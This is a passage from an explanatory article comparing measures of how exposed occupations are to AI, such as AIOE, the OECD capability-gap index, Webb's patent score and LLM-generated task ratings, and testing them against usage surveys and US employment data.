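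Yin and colleagues also used the scores in a common type of employment study that compares changes over time in more exposed and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model produced the scores. For counties, the estimates ranged from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one. If one model scored every occupation proportionally higher, the size of the estimate would change but not normally its sign. The models therefore probably also disagree about which occupations are more exposed, and a study that uses only one model's scores could reach a different conclusion with another's.

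The disagreement is largest for supervisors and for jobs that mix cognitive and physical work, as Lund and colleagues point out, while the ratings are stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work. A roofer's low score and a translator's high one are therefore fairly reliable, much more so than a construction supervisor's.

### Using old scores for new AI

Lund and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere, object to policy studies' repeated use of the 2023 scores. Eloundou and colleagues stated the limits of their method, but others often leave out those warnings when they use the scores. Lund and colleagues estimate that the best models now score 26% higher than GPT-4 on a general index of AI capability. This estimate shows that the 2023 scores describe a much weaker technology, though not how many tasks would get a new label.

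AI agents can now search the web, read long documents and use other programs, which in 2023 often required special software. When this change moves a task from E2 to E1, the task's contribution to beta doubles from 0.5 to 1. If every E2 task made this move, beta would equal the old gamma, and the average human rating would rise from 0.30 to 0.46. Tasks that leave E0 would raise the average further.

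Newer measures can also depend on old scores. Anthropic's 2026 measure of observed exposure uses records of what people do with Claude. However, Steele and Cruz (2026) explain in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* that the measure gives a task zero exposure if its 2023 beta rating is below 0.5, which is the case for about 44% of tasks. A task that LLMs could not do in 2023 would therefore still count as unexposed today, even if thousands of people were using Claude for it.

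An index's age can be an advantage. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses the 2021 AIOE to study how wages changed after ChatGPT's release. Because the index already existed, later wage changes could not have influenced its scores. It would still be a poor guide to what AI can do in 2026.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, tried to make the ratings more stable and up to date. They rewrote the labels for the AI agents of 2026. Three open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, then rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Before each rating, a search program retrieved relevant material from 34,000 news articles and 19,000 academic abstracts. The model also received O*NET data on working conditions, such as how much face-to-face contact the job involves.

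Changing only the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers changed more than 20% of the labels without this material, but less than 1.6% with it. When the two methods gave different labels, human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases. The evidence also tended to lower the scores, which suggests that models without it overestimate how much time AI saves.

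The new labels are much more stable, but that doesn't prove they are correct. A model that is always given the same articles will tend to repeat the same answer, even a wrong one. News articles also cover some jobs more than others, much as patents do. Mouchel and colleagues point out that their scores match actual use of Claude more closely than ratings made without evidence do, but the usage data in that comparison come from Anthropic and have the 2023 cutoff built in. A firmer test would be to time people doing a sample of the tasks with and without AI.

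## Where the measures disagree and how they fare against evidence

AIOE and the OECD's index differ most on lawyers and teachers. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, averaged AIOE over 22 broad job families. Legal work ranked second, at 1.39 standard deviations above the average, and education ranked fourth, at 1.02. In the OECD's results, both have a gap of 5.8, and only community and social service work has a larger gap.

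An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

| | Clerk | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| AIOE weight on verbal ability (exposure 1.0) | 6 | 20 |
| AIOE weight on manual ability (exposure 0.2) | 6 | 2 |
| **AIOE-style score** | **0.60** | **0.93** |
| Language level the job needs (AI is at 3) | 3 | 5 |
| Manipulation level the job needs (AI is at 2) | 2 | 1 |
| **OECD-style gap** | **0** | **2** |

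AIOE's weights multiply importance by level, so the lawyer's weight of 20 could be an importance of 5 times a level of 4. The clerk's score is (6 × 1.0 + 6 × 0.2) ÷ 12 = 0.60, and the lawyer's is (20 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ 22 = 0.93. Under the OECD's measure, AI meets both of the clerk's requirements but falls two levels short of the lawyer's language requirement. If the one level by which AI exceeds the lawyer's manipulation requirement offset part of that shortfall, the lawyer's gap would be 1, still larger than the clerk's.

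The required level alone can cause the conflict. If the clerk's job required twice the level of verbal ability and nothing else changed, its verbal weight would rise from 6 to 12 and its AIOE-style score from 0.60 to 0.73. If the job required level 5 language instead of level 3, the OECD-style gap would grow from 0 to 2.

The OECD's published scores also suggest that it adds up the gaps on its nine scales rather than averaging them. AI is at level 2 or 3 on every scale, so no single gap can exceed three levels, and neither can an average, yet the published scores include 5.8 and 6.4. If the scores are sums, 5.8 is an average shortfall of less than two-thirds of a level per scale, and a job like teaching can look far from AI's capabilities because it needs many abilities at once. AIOE divides by the total weight, so needing many abilities doesn't in itself change a job's score.

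Evidence on how well LLMs do legal tasks puts lawyers between their AIOE and OECD ratings. Sartor and colleagues use evaluations, collected by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, in which experienced workers judged LLM output on tasks in their own fields. An LLM judged that AI could save at least 10% of the time on 85% of legal tasks, but workers accepted only 49.8% of the legal output they saw, the lowest rate of any job family. Multiplying the two gives 42% of legal tasks done acceptably, which ranks legal work tenth of 22 job families. This seems to support both AIOE's premise that much of a lawyer's work is reading and writing of a kind that LLMs can attempt and the OECD's that the required standard is high. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so 42% is probably too low for current systems.

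Newer task ratings are closer to AIOE on this point. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven open-weight models rate every O*NET task for exposure to the AI agents of 2026. Giving the models news and research shifted exposure toward legal, financial and analytical work, as did adjusting the ratings to match how people use Claude, though that adjustment depends on data from one company's users.

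### Clerical, production and engineering work

Steele and Cruz compared several indices, including three of the four here. They used Eloundou and colleagues' automation score instead of beta. For that score, GPT-4 rated how much of each task an LLM could complete alone, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a job's score is the average over its tasks. Across tasks, the automation score has a correlation of about 0.94 with beta, so it should rank jobs similarly.

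| Type of work | AI Capability Gap index | AIOE | Automation score | Webb's AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | Highest exposure (gap 0.8) | Above average (0.69) | High | Low |
| Production | High (gap 2.0) | Well below average (−0.80) | Low | High |
| Engineering | Probably low | Above average (0.82) | Probably above average | High |

The last two columns are approximate because Steele and Cruz group jobs by the interests they suit, such as routine office work or hands-on work. The OECD entry for engineering is an inference from the large gaps the OECD finds wherever work involves complex decisions and responsibility.

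Three of the four measures treat clerical work as exposed but differ on how it compares with professional work. In AIOE, office work ranks ninth of the 22 job families, just behind engineering and well behind law, whereas in the OECD's index it is clearly first.

The measures differ on production work because they define AI differently. The OECD's index and Webb's patents cover machines in factories, whereas AIOE and the automation score cover only software. Webb's separate robot score is also relevant to factory automation.

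Engineering scores high on both AIOE and Webb's AI score, but for largely unrelated reasons. Its AIOE score is high because engineering is cognitive work, and its Webb score is high because technical inventions are easier to patent than software built on top of an LLM.

### Pay and the top of each ranking

Steele and Cruz also plotted exposure against 2022 median salaries. Exposure rises with pay in AIOE, the automation score, Webb's AI score and their own index, which uses records of what people ask Claude and ChatGPT. The relationship is strongest for AIOE. In Frey and Osborne's older scores, exposure falls as pay rises.

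AIOE also rises most steeply with job complexity, which Steele and Cruz calculated from O*NET's ratings of how demanding a job's activities are. Part of this slope is built in, because AIOE gives more weight to abilities that a job needs at a high level. A finding that AI affects complex jobs most is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from AIOE than from an index that ignores levels.

The top of each ranking shows how little the indices have in common:

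| Index | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| AI Capability Gap index | Billing clerks, file clerks, data entry keyers and similar jobs |
| AIOE | Genetic counselors, financial examiners |
| Automation score | Telephone operators, telemarketers |
| Webb's AI score | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians |

Genetic counselors explain test results to worried patients, a task close to what the OECD considers hardest for AI. The wastewater treatment result makes more sense for a measure of where inventors applied machine learning to industrial equipment than for a measure of what chatbots can do.

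Steele and Cruz respond to the disagreement by averaging five indices. In the average, routine office jobs are the most exposed and hands-on jobs the least, and healthcare has the most occupations that combine high pay with low exposure. Averaging works best when the indices have different errors. Steele and Cruz left out Anthropic's usage-based index partly because its correlation with their own index is 0.89, but they kept both AIOE and the automation score, which have a similar problem.

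### How closely the rankings agree

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) reports the correlations between AIOE, Webb's AI score and Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 ratings across 773 occupations.

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AIOE and GPT-4 ratings | 0.86 |
| AIOE and Webb's AI score | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 ratings and Webb's AI score | −0.03 |

Crowd workers rated 52 abilities in 2021 and GPT-4 rated 19,000 tasks in 2023, and the two sets of ratings produced very similar rankings of occupations. The ranking based on patents was unrelated to both.

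Patent-based and ability-based scores agree much more closely for robots than for AI. Sartor and colleagues built a robot index with AIOE's method, replacing the ten AI applications with 16 robot capabilities and the crowd workers with an LLM. Across 332 occupations, its rank correlation is 0.79 with Webb's robot score and 0.77 with a task-based robot index from Anthropic, and those two have a rank correlation of 0.70 with each other. Measures based on abilities, patents and tasks can therefore rank occupations similarly when they describe the same technology. This suggests that Webb's AI score differs from AIOE mainly because the AI in patents differs from the AI that raters have in mind, rather than because word matching doesn't work.

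None of these comparisons includes the OECD's index, and no study seems to have published its correlation with the other three. A rough check is possible for the seven job groups whose OECD scores InvestmentNews reported:

| Job group | OECD gap (lower = more exposed) | AIOE (higher = more exposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Production | 2.0 | −0.80 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 | −0.77 |
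| Sales | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 | 1.02 |
| Legal | 5.8 | 1.39 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 | 0.89 |

When both columns are ranked from most to least exposed, their rank correlation is about −0.67. The correlation across all occupations is probably less extreme, because these groups come from the two ends of the OECD's ranking and leave out 15 others. Computer work, for example, ranks highest on AIOE and may be near the middle of the OECD's list. The overall correlation would be clearly positive only if the two measures agreed strongly on the remaining groups.

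Exposure levels are even less certain than rankings. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine LLMs rate the same British job tasks using a version of Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. The models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Yin and colleagues found a similar spread for American tasks. Claims such as "a third of jobs are highly exposed" therefore deserve much less trust than claims that one job is more exposed than another.

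### Do the scores measure AI or just desk work?

Rai argues that AIOE and the GPT-4 ratings mostly relabel how cognitive a job is. AIOE correlates at 0.85 with an index of cognitive ability and at −0.91 with an index of manual ability, while the GPT-4 ratings correlate at 0.70 and −0.83. A single factor also accounts for about 88% of the variation among the scores for AIOE's separate applications. Both indices correlate much more weakly with how routine a job is (−0.33 and −0.30), the trait economists traditionally used to explain automation.

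Both scores are associated with higher wages, but the relationship reverses once Rai controls for cognitive content. The same control almost eliminates the divergence in wages between exposed and unexposed jobs that began before ChatGPT, which might otherwise suggest that the indices had anticipated AI's effects. Webb's AI score has a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive content, and its modest relationship with wages doesn't reverse. It is therefore more distinct from cognitive content, though not necessarily more accurate, and Rai doesn't test its validity.

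AIOE's high correlation with cognitive ability is partly unavoidable because researchers calculate the index from O*NET's ability ratings. Sartor and colleagues show the same effect in their index for robots. When they replaced their capability ratings with a 1 for each of 19 physical abilities and a 0 for everything else, the simplified index still had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the full one. The result for the GPT-4 ratings is more informative because those ratings are based on tasks, not abilities.

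LLMs are better at desk work than at plumbing, so even an accurate index of exposure to LLMs should be strongly related to jobs' cognitive content. Rai's result is therefore consistent with the scores being accurate, but it does mean that a researcher who finds a change in highly exposed jobs can't easily tell whether the cause was AI or something else that affected desk jobs at the same time.

Henseke and colleagues compared online job advertisements in Britain before and after ChatGPT's release. Vacancies fell more in exposed occupations, whichever of the nine raters' exposure scores they used. When they allowed for a separate trend in jobs that people can do from home, the estimate was positive and significant with seven raters' scores and slightly negative with the other two. The combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero. A study that used exposure scores without this control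 could easily have attributed the fall in vacancies to AI.

### Whether exposed workers use AI

If a score measures where AI is useful, people in high-scoring jobs should use it more. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* with a nationally representative online survey of US workers. They asked each respondent which of the ten most important O*NET activities for their occupation they regularly did, and then which of those they used generative AI for. They asked these questions in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026.

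The researchers compared the answers with AIOE, Webb's AI score, the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues and an older machine-learning index. Depending on the index, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. If each index was tested alone, the figures for occupations would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.2 and 0.7. The best index is therefore useful, but the worst provides almost no information about who uses generative AI. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it, so much of the variation is between people doing nearly the same job, which no occupation-level score could capture.

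Clerical workers use AI less than their exposure scores would suggest. Bick and colleagues mention modest technology skills, compliance rules and data privacy as possible reasons. Workers in jobs with a lot of autonomy use it more than their scores would suggest, perhaps because nobody has to approve the tools. But a survey of workers can't detect automation that runs without them. If a company's chatbot answers half of its customers' questions, the remaining customer service staff may never use AI themselves.

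Chat records don't rely on people's memories, but task-level measures from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot have correlations below 0.4 with one another and with the survey. A classifier that reads a chat usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it tends to choose a generic task. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations end up under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. A lawyer's chat about editing a contract would probably end up there. This problem affects every index that uses chat records, including the one by Steele and Cruz.

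### Whether employment falls in exposed jobs

In a 2026 newsletter, the economist Gad Levanon compared exposure with changes in US employment, using the government's survey of employers. Levanon first removed the average growth of each occupation's industries, so that an occupation wouldn't look threatened merely because its industries were shrinking. Across 29 groups of white-collar occupations, adjusted growth in 2023–25 correlated at +0.28 with AIOE and +0.05 with the score of Eloundou and colleagues. If high exposure led to job losses, both correlations should be clearly negative.

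| Occupation | Growth per year, 2015–19 | Growth per year, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |

Levanon concludes that these indices are the wrong tool for predicting job losses and that what matters is how far a job can be reduced to a procedure someone can specify and check. This is close to the OECD's finding that AI is nearest to "codifiable tasks", and the OECD index ranks clerks and lawyers in the order the employment figures suggest. However, Levanon didn't test that index, and the OECD published it after these employment changes, so the match isn't a successful prediction. Some occupations also don't fit, because office work has the smallest gap of any group, but employment of secretaries went from shrinking by 2.5% a year to growing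 by 0.9%, and employment of general office clerks barely changed.

The correlations are weak evidence. With only 29 groups, a correlation of 0.28 or larger in either direction would occur by chance about one time in seven. Leaving out manual jobs also removes the contrast that AIOE captures best. The employment data pool three years, so they include little of 2025 and nothing of 2026. They also follow a hiring boom during the pandemic, and companies that had hired too many customer service staff would have cut them with or without AI. The test does rule out, fairly convincingly, a strong tendency for white-collar jobs with high AIOE scores to have shrunk by 2025.

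Steele and Cruz describe a 2025 payroll study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment fell by up to 13% among early- and mid-career workers in the occupations where AI could fully automate the most tasks. The study used scores from Eloundou and colleagues and usage data from Anthropic. Critics attribute the fall in entry-level hiring to remote work rather than AI. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December 2026, reports that surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries don't indicate widespread displacement, though the risk appears larger for early-career and low-skilled workers.

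Defenders of the indices can also reply that job growth doesn't refute an exposure score, since AI may lower prices and bring in more customers. If AI halves the time per return, a hypothetical tax office that spent 100 hours on 100 returns needs only 50 hours. But if demand rises to 250 returns, it needs 125 hours and has to hire. The office's employment grows whenever demand more than doubles, even though AI has changed the job as much as the score implied. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) makes the same argument about whole industries.

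The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects computer and mathematical jobs, the most exposed family in AIOE, to grow by 7%, compared with about 4% for all occupations, according to the news site TechInformed. It expects AI to increase demand for data scientists and to let computers handle more of the work of customer service representatives.

The reply is sound, but if a high score is compatible with both growth and decline, employment figures can't confirm the score either, and a government can't use it alone to decide who needs retraining. Which tasks AI takes over may be more informative than how many. Steele and Cruz cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that automating an occupation's expert tasks opens it to more workers but lowers wages, while automating its simpler tasks raises wages but opens it to fewer workers. Wages could therefore rise in one occupation and fall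 in another with the same beta score, because beta doesn't account for how long a task takes to learn.
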